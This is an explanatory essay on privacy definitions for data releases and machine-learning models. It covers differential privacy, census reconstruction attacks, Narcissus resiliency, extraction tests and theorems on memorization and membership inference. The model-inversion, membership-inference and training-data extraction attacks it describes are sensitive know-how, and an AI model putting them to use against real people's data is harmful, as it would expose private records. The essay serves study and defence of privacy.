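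Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, give the clearest reply. They imagine a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. If a doctor reads in Byron's file that he has the disease, the doctor learns something about Ada. But if a scientist could give Byron the disease, Ada's health would stay the same. Learning a fact and changing it are different operations, and statisticians write them differently:

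Pr[output | Byron's record = x] for learning that his record says x

Pr[output | do(Byron's record = x)] for making it say x

Differential privacy limits how much the output can depend on x in the second expression, no matter how the records are related. It limits this dependence in the first expression only under further assumptions, such as that the records are independent. The causal limit in the second expression applies to the effect of one person's survey record, not the effect of the disease itself. Ada's disease can affect the output through her own record and, because Byron may inherit it, through his, so its effect can be as large as 2ε.

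Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made a similar distinction between secrets *from* a person and secrets *about* a person. He replied to Liu and colleagues in the comments under their article that the guarantee of differential privacy still holds when records are correlated, because the person's participation does not cause any disclosure that follows. Mittal answered that users may expect a different guarantee. Many designers apply differential privacy to social or genetic data without asking whether a person's relatives could reveal the secret.

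Tschantz and colleagues prove that McSherry is right about the mathematics, but Mittal's complaint is about what people are told. The hospital keeps its word if it tells Ben's family that their records will make little difference to what anyone learns, but not if it tells them that nobody can find out who in the family is ill.

### Photos, people and families

Sometimes the pattern a model learns describes one person. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model for its office door on 20 photos of each of its 40 employees. Given a new photo, the model returns a score for each employee. An attacker who knows an employee's name starts with a plain grey image, makes small changes to the pixels, keeps those that raise the score for that name, and repeats this many times. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can calculate which changes will raise the score. If the attack works,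 the result is a rough likeness of the employee's face, though it may not match any of the 20 photos.

This kind of model inversion recovers a typical input for a class. Here the class is one woman, so the typical input looks like her. If the class were "people with beards", the attacker would get a generic bearded face, which would expose nobody.

Whether the company's model has leaked anything depends on how many of the woman's 20 photos we remove for the comparison. If we remove one, the model barely changes, because the other 19 show the same face. Any other 20 photos of her would also have produced much the same model, so her face looks like a population-level pattern, where the population is photos of her. If we remove all 20, the model no longer has a class for her and the attack fails.

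The protected unit is the data we remove. The table shows how a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per photo weakens for larger units, since the permitted factor for k photos is e^(kε).

| Protected unit | Photos removed | Permitted change in the probability of any outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One photo | 1 | a factor of 1.1 |
| One employee | 20 | a factor of 7.4 |
| Two sisters who both work there | 40 | a factor of 55 |
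| All the employees | 800 | a factor of more than 10³⁴ |

To give each employee the protection that the table shows for one photo, the company would have to lower ε to 0.005 per photo. The model would then probably be useless for the door, because it can only recognise an employee by depending heavily on her photos. It has to reveal something about her face to work, so the company has to decide who may query it.

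Differential privacy can also protect a unit smaller than a record. Bai and colleagues use a version that protects one entry in a table, such as Ana's diagnosis. Its protection weakens in the same way when several entries together reveal information about her.

It is hard to decide how many relatives to protect as a single unit. Protecting Ada and Byron together would cover the disease they share, but Byron also shares genes with cousins he has never met. Ghosh and Kleinberg ask whether Zeus's privacy, in a database of all his descendants, is threatened more by a few close relatives or by a "dragnet" of faint resemblances to hundreds of distant ones. For a contagious disease, Bai and colleagues point out that one infected person could in principle have affected everyone else's record. Avoiding all risk would then require a release that looks the same as one from an empty database, which would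 be worthless. According to *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), treating correlated people as one entry protects them, but the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows.

Choosing the unit therefore partly means deciding whose information it is. McSherry asked whether people have a right to stop their relatives from contributing a genome to keep their own genome secret. If they do, the family is the right unit, and one cousin who objects could block a medical study. Otherwise, Byron has to accept that Ada can reveal things about him.

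### Predictions about people who gave no data

In 2012 the press reported that some American retailers were identifying pregnant customers from their shopping. The retailers looked at what customers had bought before they started buying baby products, found early signs of pregnancy, and searched for the same signs in other customers' purchases. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) uses this example to argue that people need protection from predictions based on other people's data, even if those people are anonymous and agreed to share it.

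Mühlhoff proposes that predicting sensitive information about a person from the data of many others violates their predictive privacy if it is done against their will or without their knowledge and leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. *The Predictive Privacy Project*, a page on his website, has a broader version, in which the prediction alone is enough.

Under Mühlhoff's definition, a prediction can violate privacy even if it is wrong. A retailer that wrongly decides a teenager is pregnant and sends baby adverts to her parents' house may do her serious harm, but it hasn't leaked a secret about her, because she isn't pregnant. Some leaks, meanwhile, do no harm, such as proof that a person is in a census that was supposed to count everyone. Mühlhoff writes that a violation of predictive privacy does not consist of stealing or leaking information, so he can be right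 about the retailers even if Dwork and her colleagues are right about what counts as leakage.

Mühlhoff objects partly to what he calls the prediction gap. Suppose the hospital's model gives each of ten people a 70% chance of tuberculosis. If the estimates are sound, about seven are ill. An employer who turns away all ten treats a statement about the group as a fact about each person, and so rejects about three healthy people. More accurate models would reduce this problem, but Mühlhoff would still object, because he thinks it is generally wrong to treat people according to predictions, even reasonable ones. Taken literally, that would rule out a good deal of preventive medicine, though he accepts that society has to weigh the harm against the benefits case by case.

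Other writers think the wrong is done to a group. In Mühlhoff's summary of the literature on group privacy, Luciano Floridi, Brent Mittelstadt and others noticed that algorithms sort people into unnamed groups that discrimination law does not recognise. One lender, for example, considered whether applicants typed in capital letters. People who type in capitals have no association to defend them and mostly don't know they form a group, so these writers propose giving the group itself a right to privacy. Mühlhoff thinks a prediction can wrong one person without any such group. He instead gives the people who supply the data a duty to make sure companies don't use it against others. It is hard to see how ordinary users could carry out this duty, since he also says most of them don't know what models their data will train.

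One can also argue that inference violates no one's rights. If a friend refuses wine at dinner and another guest guesses that she is pregnant, the guest has only thought about something everybody could see. It would be odd to say that the guest violated her rights by guessing, though telling the whole table might be wrong. The retailers also reasoned from purchases they had seen, but they did so for large numbers of people who did not expect it, and they acted on the results. It is unsettled whether this makes the inference itself wrong or only what the retailers did with it. Gerdon and Longin (2025), in *When Does Inference-making Violate Individuals' Privacy (Rights)?*, treat the question as open and suggest studying which inferences the public accepts.

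Whether such inference violates privacy affects what companies may claim. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff complains that firms can profile people under "the flag of state of the art privacy safeguards" by using differential privacy or federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A retailer could add enough noise to hide every customer in its training data and still predict which new customers are pregnant. Protecting those new customers requires limits on what the retailer may predict or how it may use the predictions.

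## How can a definition discount what anyone could have guessed?

The US Census Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census largely because of an attack its own staff had tried on the 2010 results. They used the published tables to reconstruct a record for every resident, with a census block, age, sex, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). When they compared these records with the confidential ones, 46.48% matched somebody in the same block on every item. Whether that is a lot depends on the baseline, the match rate an attacker could achieve without the tables.

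### Matches by chance

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the bureau had never calculated a baseline, and they estimated one. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes, filled them with people whose ages and sexes followed the national pattern, and then drew more age-sex pairs at random. In 52.6% of cases, somebody in the block matched the drawn pair. Guessing that everyone has the block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the bureau's 46.48%.

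Chance matches are common because the average person lives in a block of about 250 people, and a block of that size has a 75.8% chance of containing any randomly chosen combination of age and sex. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time, while the bureau's records matched on all the items about 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the tables give ages in five-year groups, so anyone who knows the group will guess the exact age about one time in five. If this explains the 20% match rate, the tables had already revealed nearly everything else about the people in those small blocks.

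Another critique, *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, calls guessing the majority race a "simple inference non-attack", because the census is supposed to let people make such inferences.

Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that an intruder could not tell which of the reconstructed records were right. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, showed how an intruder might. Their program starts with random records and adjusts them until their statistics come close to the published ones. They ran it 100 times and ranked each record by how often it appeared in the results. The real census records are secret, so they tested the method on synthetic ones released by the bureau. In one test they took a census tract (a group of neighbouring blocks) from each state and ignored which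 block each person lived in. Even when they listed half as many top-ranked records as there were distinct records in the tract, more than 90% of those listed were in the data.

They compared these results with several baselines, including attackers who knew how common each kind of person is in the country, the state or the county. For the strictest baseline, they split each tract's records at random, computed the statistics from one half, and let the attacker guess from the other half. Their program beat all the other baselines when it started from random records, and it beat the strictest one too when it started from the attacker's half. The published statistics therefore revealed something beyond even an unrealistically good knowledge of the distribution. However, the ranking doesn't give the probability that a particular record is right, so an attacker would not know how far down the list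 to trust it.

*An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata* (Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and counted how many people shared each record. The records at the top of the ranking were also the most common, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.99. Records that belonged to only one person, who would be easiest to identify, did not appear near the top. Dick and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection by arguing that an attacker doesn't need to know which record is whose. If two men of the same age have identical records, finding the record exposes both. That is true, but the more people share a record, the more likely somebody who knows the area would have guessed it.

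The bureau's own researchers chose a baseline that removes one person at a time. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) imagine a block with 20 residents: 12 non-Hispanic White, 5 non-Hispanic Black, 1 non-Hispanic Asian, 1 Hispanic White and 1 Hispanic Black. Suppose an attacker knows everybody's name, age and sex. If the census leaves out one of the 12 non-Hispanic White residents, the attacker's best guess about that person's race and ethnicity stays the same. If it leaves out the only Hispanic White resident, the block's tables no longer include anyone Hispanic and White, so an attacker who guesses from them will be wrong. If that person's record is included, the attacker can reconstruct the 20 records, match them to the names by age and sex, and get the right answer.

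When the researchers used age groups instead of exact ages, they could prove from the published tables alone that they had reconstructed every record correctly in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. This also answers the objection that an intruder couldn't know which records were right. In these blocks, 3.4 million people differed from the most common combination of race and ethnicity in their block, so guessing that combination would always be wrong for them. The final version of the paper, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, reports that between 60.3% and 95.4% of the inferences about such people were correct. The gain is somewhat smaller than it looks, because an attacker with names could also have guessed some people's ethnicity from their surnames, as in the North Carolina study.

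So the overall match rate was weak evidence of leakage, but the results for unusual people in small blocks were much stronger evidence. A general definition has to distinguish such cases without requiring a new baseline for each dataset.

### Comparing the attacker with the best fixed guess

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proposed a definition called reconstruction robustness. Their attacker knows every training record except one, has the finished model, and tries to reconstruct the missing record. Rachel Cummings and colleagues later used a similar definition. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, write the common idea as

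Pr[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε · max Pr[R(T, z*) = 1] + δ

Here z is what the attacker outputs after seeing the model trained on S. The rule R defines success, with R(S, z) = 1 if z is a good enough reconstruction of something in S. T is a fresh dataset drawn in the same way as S, and z* is a guess fixed in advance, without seeing any model. The maximum is over all such guesses. The attacker's probability of success may be at most e^ε times that of the best such guess, plus a small allowance δ.

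This baseline explains why a value of ε that is too large to prevent membership inference can still prevent reconstruction. Suppose the missing record is a string of 100 random zeros and ones. The best fixed guess is right about once in 10^30 attempts. If the learner satisfies differential privacy with ε = 10, access to the model can raise that chance by a factor of at most 22,000, which still leaves it below one in 10^25. In membership inference, the attacker starts with a 50% chance of being right, and multiplying that by 22,000 gives more than 100%, so the bound does not limit the attacker. Balle and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on what the attacker knows, ε can grow with the number of values in a record and still prevent reconstruction, as long as it grows more slowly than that number.

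Cohen and colleagues found that the definition can fail when nearly every dataset contains the same item. In their example, each image in a dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2, and otherwise a photo of a random citizen. Suppose each dataset has 20 images and there are 10 million citizens, with one photo of each. The best fixed guess is the Mona Lisa, which is right 99.9999% of the time because only about one dataset in a million consists entirely of citizens' photos.

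Suppose a second attacker studies the model and recovers a real citizen's photo from the training set in 60% of attempts. In the other 40%, the output is a blur that matches nothing. This is plainly a leak, since nobody could have picked the right citizen from 10 million without the model. But 60% is below the 99.9999% baseline, so the definition doesn't count it as one. Even an attacker who recovered a citizen's photo every time would beat the baseline by only 0.0001 percentage points.

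The problem is less serious in the setting that Balle and colleagues studied, where only the missing image counts. Guessing the Mona Lisa every time is then right half the time. An attacker who recovers 60% of the citizens' photos, and guesses the Mona Lisa whenever no citizen's face appears, is right 80% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. The definition fails when the attacker may choose among many records and one of them is easy to guess. The census match rate had a similar weakness, because a reconstructed record counted as a success if it matched anyone in the block.

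### Setting a threshold for easy guesses

One repair is to ignore successes that would have been easy anyway. Cohen and colleagues tried a definition with two numbers, a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) for what counts as easy and a limit on successes that are not easy. They call the limit ε, but it is an ordinary probability, so we can write it as α to avoid confusion:

Pr[R(S, z) = 1 and Pr[R(T, z) = 1] ≤ τ] ≤ α

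The attacker now scores only if z is right about the real dataset and would rarely be right about a fresh one. Suppose τ = 1% and α = 5%. The Mona Lisa appears in almost every fresh dataset, above the 1% threshold, so outputting it scores nothing. A particular citizen's photo appears in only about one fresh dataset in a million, so recovering it does score. The attacker who recovers such photos scores 60%, above the 5% limit, so this correctly counts as a leak under the definition.

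But these values don't work for every kind of secret. Suppose each record is a random yes or no, and the attacker picks one person and guesses that person's answer. Any guess is right about a fresh dataset half the time, so with τ = 1% no guess can score, and even an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset would pass. If we raise τ to 50%, every correct guess scores. Then α must be at least 50% too, because someone who always guesses "yes" for the first person is right half the time without seeing anything. But with those values, an algorithm could pass even if an attacker recovered a citizen's photo in half of all attempts. Whoever applies the definition has to decide what counts as an easy guess for each kind of data.

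### Scoring the same guess twice

Cohen and colleagues removed the threshold by comparing each attacker with that same attacker's success on other data. They call the resulting definition Narcissus resiliency, after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection. The condition is

Pr[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(T, z) = 1] + δ

On both sides of the inequality, the attacker sees a model trained on S and outputs z. We check z against S on the left and against a fresh dataset T, which was not used in training, on the right. The inequality must hold for every attacker and for every distribution in a family the designer chooses.

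The Mona Lisa is as likely to be in T as in S, so outputting it gains the attacker nothing. The attacker who recovers a citizen's photo is right about S 60% of the time, but the same output is right about T only 0.6 times in a million, because it has to be a photo and that citizen has to turn up again. The table gives the results under all three definitions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 for the first and last.

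| Definition | Attacker who always outputs the Mona Lisa | Attacker who recovers a citizen's photo 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed guess | No leak: 99.9999% against a baseline of 99.9999% | No leak: 60% against a baseline of 99.9999% |
| Threshold (τ = 1%, α = 5%) | No leak: scores 0%, and the limit is 5% | Leak: scores 60%, and the limit is 5% |
| Narcissus resiliency | No leak: 99.9999% on S and 99.9999% on T | Leak: 60% on S and 0.00006% on T |

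An attacker gains nothing under this definition by falling back on a likely guess. Suppose the second attacker outputs the Mona Lisa instead of a blur whenever the attack fails. The success rate rises to almost 100% on S, but it also rises to 40% on T, so the ratio of the two rates falls from a million to 2.5.

The definition also works for yes-or-no answers. If an algorithm publishes the whole dataset, an attacker can be right about one person's answer every time on S and half the time on T. The definition counts this as a leak at ε = 0.1 but allows it at ε = 1, because twice the baseline is less than e times the baseline. If the attacker has to get ten people's answers right, the success rates are 100% on S and one in 1,024 on T, so the algorithm fails at ε = 1 as well. Nobody has to choose τ any more, but the result still depends on R and ε.

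Under Narcissus resiliency, we would score the census experiments differently. Dick and colleagues compared two lists of guesses, one from the published statistics and one from the held-out half, and scored both on the half they had attacked. We would instead take the list from the statistics and score it on both halves. If five people in a tract share a record, a random split puts at least one of them in each half 93.75% of the time. Most of the common records that Sánchez and colleagues found at the top of the ranking would therefore match the held-out half too, and would count for little. A correct guess about the only Hispanic White resident of a block would count for much more, since a fresh draw of residents would seldom include someone with the same details.

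For the census, though, nobody can say exactly what a fresh draw would be. There was only one 2010 population, and splitting it in half is a convenient substitute for drawing another. The definition also assumes that we know the distribution T is drawn from. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) extends it to attackers who are unsure of that distribution.

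### Membership inference and differential privacy as special cases

We can turn Narcissus resiliency into other privacy definitions by changing what counts as success. For membership inference, the attacker outputs a rule that labels any record "in" or "out". We pick a random record from the dataset and count a success if the rule labels it "in". For the hospital's model, the rule might label a record "in" whenever the model is more than 90% confident of the patient's actual diagnosis. If the rule labels 70% of the records in S and 55% of those in T "in", the attacker has an advantage of 15 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues proved that an algorithm limits every such advantage to δ if and only if it satisfies Narcissus resiliency with ε = 0, the same δ and this definition of success. The memorization gap used in experiments on hidden attributes is calculated by a similar subtraction.

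Differential privacy is harder to express this way because it doesn't depend on a data distribution. Cohen and colleagues replace the random datasets with two fixed ones, S₀ and S₁, that differ in one record. A coin toss decides which one the algorithm uses. The attacker sees the result, and we check the attacker's output against the dataset the algorithm used and then against the other one.

Suppose S₀ contains Ana's record and S₁ has somebody else's in its place. We count a success when the dataset we check against is S₀ and the model rates Ana more likely than not to have tuberculosis. In the earlier example, this rating has a 22.1% chance when the hospital trains on S₀ and a 20% chance when it trains on S₁. The coin picks each dataset half the time, so the success rate is 11.05% when we check against the dataset the hospital used and 10% when we check against the other. The ratio is 1.105,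 the most that differential privacy allows at ε = 0.1. If we require the inequality for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible meaning of success, we recover differential privacy, apart from a factor of two in δ.

Narcissus resiliency is a weaker requirement than differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes the exact share of people with some property, without noise, unless the share is close to 0% or 100%. The attacker has to guess whether a particular person has the property. With 10,000 patients, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm may publish any share between about 5% and 95%. If the patients are independent draws, knowing that 11.2% of them have tuberculosis helps the attacker about equally in guessing about a patient in the data and about a new one.

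The algorithm has to avoid revealing rare properties. Suppose one person in a million has a certain disease, and a hospital with 1,000 patients reports that one of them has it. An attacker who guesses at random which patient has the disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The same guess about the person in the same position in a fresh dataset would have only a one in a million chance.

Differential privacy forbids publishing exact shares because an attacker may already know about everyone else in the data, like the one who knew about the other 522 women in Jessie's census count. The comparison with a fresh dataset assumes an attacker who knows only the distribution and the published figure. A definition based on that comparison therefore protects well against strangers, but not against someone who already has most of the records.

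### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

Narcissus resiliency can also fail when an organisation publishes more than once. Suppose a dataset consists of two random 20-bit strings, x and y, and the attacker wants x. One release publishes y, which is unrelated to x. Another publishes the positions where x and y differ. This is the one-time pad from Dwork and Naor's proof, so on its own it also reveals nothing about x, but an attacker with both releases can work out x exactly.

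An attacker with both releases can remove the pad and recover x. The reconstruction always matches the real dataset but matches a fresh one only about once in a million times. The organisation itself supplies the side information, and each release on its own satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero.

Differential privacy does not have this problem, because its guarantees weaken only gradually as releases accumulate. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for one restricted version of their definition, which uses pairs of neighbouring datasets and has ε = 0. In general, an organisation that relies on Narcissus resiliency has to analyse all its releases together.

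### Tighter limits on a guess

Differential privacy protects against many kinds of attack at once, so we can also use it to calculate how far a model could improve a particular guess. Suppose a guess about someone has probability p of being right before the attacker sees the model. The limit from reconstruction robustness is e^ε · p, which is useless whenever it exceeds 100%. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, proved that after seeing the model the probability is at most

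e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

This amounts to multiplying the odds, instead of the probability, by e^ε. The table compares the two limits at ε = 3, where e^ε is about 20.

| Chance that the guess is right beforehand | Limit from multiplying the probability | Limit from multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 95.3% |
| 10% | none | 69.1% |
| 1% | 20.1% | 16.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

The difference matters most for guesses that are already fairly easy, such as a common diagnosis. The chance p is calculated for the guess the attacker actually makes, as in Narcissus resiliency, so an easy guess about one secret doesn't reduce the leakage counted for a surprising guess about another.

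Swanberg and colleagues also cover attacks on many people at once. Suppose an attacker guesses a secret about each of ten people, with a 10% chance of being right about each beforehand. At ε = 1, the chance of being right about each person rises to at most 23.2%, so the attacker can expect at most 2.3 correct guesses instead of 1. This calculation assumes the ten secrets are independent, so it would not hold for ten members of a family with a contagious disease.

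### A test for one finished model

Narcissus resiliency is a property of a training method, so to check it we need to know how the developer trained the model and where the data came from. Someone who gets a chatbot to output a private letter may know neither. For such cases, Cohen and colleagues propose a separate test of whether a particular string x, such as the letter, is extractable from a particular model.

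Earlier researchers had counted a string x as extractable if some efficient program could take the model as input and output x. Taken literally, this makes every string extractable, because the program could ignore the model and print a stored copy of x. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested that the program should be shorter than x. This rules out storing a full copy, but a string such as "34" repeated 1,000 times still counts as extractable, because a 16-character Python program can print all 2,000 characters without any model.

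Cohen and colleagues instead compare the program with the shortest program that could output x on its own. The length of that shortest program is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). It depends on the programming language, so the test has to name one. They measure the quality of an extraction by

1 − (length of the program that uses the model) / K(x)

A quality near 1 means that most of x must have come from the model. If a 200-character program can get a model to output a letter, and the shortest program that prints the letter without the model is 10,000 characters long, the quality is 0.98. For the repeated "34", a program that uses the model would be no shorter than one that doesn't, so the quality is zero or less.

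By this measure, some attacks on image generators are very convincing. In one that Cohen and colleagues discuss, researchers recovered training images from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, by entering the images' captions. The program needs to contain only a caption, which is far smaller than the image. But the researchers had taken the captions from the training data. Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable form of Narcissus resiliency prevents extraction by attackers who see only the model, but it doesn't stop attackers who can look up which prompts to enter.

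The test works poorly for short secrets. A ten-digit phone number has a complexity of perhaps 20 characters, and almost any program that queries a model is longer than that. An attacker can pass the test by extracting 1,000 phone numbers with one program but not by extracting a single number, even though the harm to that number's owner is the same.

It is also impossible to apply exactly, because no program can calculate K(x) for every string. In practice, people run x through compression software and see how much it shrinks, but a string that doesn't shrink may still have a short description. For example, cryptographers can stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random, and anyone with the seed could print that string without the model. Cohen and colleagues showed that, if such methods are secure, no efficient check can always distinguish a real extraction from a fake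 one of this kind.

Finally, the test does not discount common knowledge. No short program can print the Bible, so a chatbot that recites it on request easily passes the test, even though the text was probably in the training data many times and reveals nothing about anyone. Cohen and colleagues suggest counting only strings that appear in at most a few training records. Applying that rule requires searching the training data, which outsiders usually cannot do.

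## What do attacks prove when the attacker is given the data distribution?

Narcissus resiliency discounts population patterns by checking an attacker's output against a fresh dataset. Theorists also use a simpler method, assuming that the attacker already knows the whole data distribution, D. An attacker who knows how common tuberculosis is among patients of every age, district and set of symptoms cannot learn those patterns from the hospital's model. Anything else this attacker learns from the model must depend on which records were in the training set.

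An attacker who is given the data distribution is stronger than almost any real one, so a model that resists this attacker also resists any attacker who knows less. A successful attack is harder to interpret than a failed one, because it may rely on knowledge that no real attacker has.

### Measuring memorization in bits

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, used this idea to measure how much a model holds about its training records. They imagine an observer who knows D but not S, and ask how far the observer's uncertainty about S falls on seeing the model:

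I(S; A(S) | D) = H(S | D) − H(S | A(S), D)

H is the observer's remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the observer thinks Ana is equally likely to live in any of eight districts, which is 3 bits. If the model narrows the choice to two districts, 1 bit remains, so the model holds 2 bits about where she lives. Statisticians call this reduction in uncertainty conditional mutual information.

The measure leaves out population patterns because the observer already knows them, but it includes facts about the sample as a whole. A model that revealed only that 112 of the 1,000 patients had tuberculosis would score about 5 bits, even though the count doesn't reveal which patients had it.

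A learner that knew the data distribution D could score zero by ignoring the training records and outputting the best model for D. Real learners have to discover D from the records, which is why they may have to memorize some of them.

### Why accurate models may have to memorize

A learner memorizes a record's label if a model trained with the record predicts that label, but a model trained without it probably would not. The hospital's model did this when it predicted tuberculosis from Ana's high blood pressure and knee pain. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that learners may need to memorize labels to get close to the best possible accuracy, because real data often have a "long tail" of rare cases, many of which appear in the training set only once.

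We can adapt an extreme example from Brown and colleagues to the hospital. Suppose half of all patients have one of 1,000 uncommon conditions, each equally frequent, and the other half have conditions so rare that no two patients are likely to share one. Among 1,000 training records, about 800 will then be the only example of their condition, about 300 with an uncommon condition and 500 with a very rare one. If the learner ignored all 800, the model would fail on about 15% of future patients, whose uncommon conditions it could have recognised from a single example. The 500 very rare cases are useless for future predictions, but the learner can't distinguish them from the other 300, so it has to remember all 800.

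Brown and colleagues proved that a learner may also have to memorize irrelevant details. In one of their tasks, each record is a list of d yes-or-no values and belongs to one of many groups. Each group fixes a few of the values, and the rest are random. The learner has to identify the group of a new record. If it has seen many records from a group, it can find the values they share and discard the others, but if it has seen only one, it can't distinguish the fixed values from the random ones and has to keep most of the record. In the version they analysed, with 1,000 groups and 10,000 values, each group would fix only about 4% of the values.

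When there are as many equally common groups as training records, about 37% of the records are each the only one from their group. Brown and colleagues proved that any learner with near-optimal accuracy must then produce a model that holds a constant fraction of the information in the training set, most of it irrelevant to the task. In a simplified next-word prediction task, the model must hold nearly all the information in a large subset of the records.

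A proof that the information is in the model does not provide a practical way to extract it. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data and attacked them by searching for inputs that the models confidently assigned to a chosen group. On average, the attacks recovered over 97% of the values in records that were alone in their group.

The theorems depend on having little data for each group. With enough records, every group appears several times and the learner can discard the noise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds that memorization is necessary when the learner has a single relevant example. The proofs by Brown and colleagues further assume that the groups are unrelated, which is a large simplification for language or images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization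 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. Where the results apply, differential privacy must reduce accuracy somewhat, because it limits how much a model can hold about its records. The people most affected are from small groups, whose records are the most useful to memorize and the easiest to recognise.

### Recognising records in any accurate model

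A measure in bits doesn't show how many people a model exposes. A model that stores a million bits about one patient scores the same as a model that stores one bit about each of a million patients. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kind of conditional mutual information that comes closer to counting records. Records are drawn from D in pairs, and a coin toss decides which record in each pair the learner trains on. The observer sees both records but not the result of the toss, so the model can reveal at most one bit about each pair, however long the records are.

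They applied this to stochastic convex optimization, a simple mathematical model of machine learning. The learner chooses a list of numbers, called parameters, and each record determines a penalty for every possible choice. The goal is to minimize the average penalty over D, but the learner has only a random sample from D, which is why the problem is called "stochastic". "Convex" means that the penalties form a bowl, so a learner that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Neural networks have much more complicated penalties, but engineers train them with similar downhill steps.

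The learner's tolerance, t, is the most by which its average penalty may exceed the lowest possible one. Attias and colleagues call it ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The learner has to meet this tolerance, with high probability, for every possible D. Roughly 1/t² training records are enough, no matter how many values each record has. Attias and colleagues constructed a problem in which every such learner reveals a number of coin tosses proportional to 1/t². A learner with more data doesn't have to reveal more, because it can use about 1/t² records and ignore the rest.

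The paper then turns this result into a membership inference attack by someone who knows D. The attacker almost never mistakes a fresh record for a training record, yet correctly identifies a number of training records proportional to 1/t². For a learner that uses no more data than it needs, that number is a constant fraction of the training set, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem requires each record to contain at least about n² log n values.

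In the constructed problem, each record is a list of yes-or-no values, written as positive and negative numbers of equal size, and the best model points in the direction of the average record in the data distribution D. The learner doesn't know this average and has to estimate it from the training records, so the model points slightly further towards each of those records than it otherwise would. A fresh record had no influence on the model, and when records have very many values, chance alone rarely aligns it as closely with the model. The attacker scores records by this alignment, after using D to subtract the true average so that a record doesn't score highly merely for being typical.

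### From recognising records to producing them

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record. Levi and Dagan showed how an attacker who is allowed to design the data distribution can use a good membership test to produce records instead. Their game has four steps.

1. The attacker designs a family of distributions. Nature picks one of them and tells the attacker which.
2. The attacker draws N candidate records from it. The data distribution for the rest of the game gives each candidate on this list the same probability.
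3. Nature draws n training records from the list. The learner, who sees only those n records, trains a model on them.
4. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and outputs the ones it flags.

Suppose N = n²/δ, the test flags at least a share q of the training records, and its false-positive rate is at most about δ²/n². Levi and Dagan proved that, if δ is much smaller than q, then with probability at least 1 minus a small multiple of δ, the attacker outputs only training records. On average, the attacker recovers a number of records proportional to q × n. The result holds for any learner and any test that meets those two conditions on the attacker's list.

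A numerical example shows how the proof works. If n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the list has 100²/0.01 = 1,000,000 candidates.

The chance that any candidate appears twice among the 100 training records is about 0.5%, so we can treat the records as 100 different candidates. The false-positive rate has to be about 0.01²/100², or 1 in 100 million. Over a million candidates, the expected number of false accusations is 0.01, so the chance of even one is at most 1%. If the test flags half of the training records, the attacker recovers about 50. Even if we count the attack as a complete failure whenever there is a duplicate or a false accusation, the average number recovered is still at least 48.

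An attacker who picked 50 candidates at random, without the model, would expect to get only 0.005 right. But the list contains 10,000 times as many candidates as training records, so the attack needs an extremely low false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False accusations among a million candidates | Share of the output that is real, with 50 records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
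| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99.98% |

Real data rarely come from a list that someone could search. Levi and Dagan therefore also construct a distribution with N categories, each with an enormous number of possible records. They compare a category to a short description of an image, such as "plumber eating spaghetti", which fits a vast number of pictures. Within a category, each record's values are divided into blocks, and all the values in a block are equal except for a few that the category fixes in advance. For each category, the attacker computes a weighted sum of the relevant model parameters in each block, and the sign of the sum gives that block's value. This produces one complete candidate record per category, which the attacker then tests. Levi and Dagan prove that, in stochastic convex optimization, such an attack recovers a constant fraction of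 the training set from any sufficiently accurate learner.

This construction requires the number of values in each record to grow at least as fast as n⁸, where n is the number of training records. For 100 training records, that is 10¹⁶ values per record, before logarithmic and constant factors.

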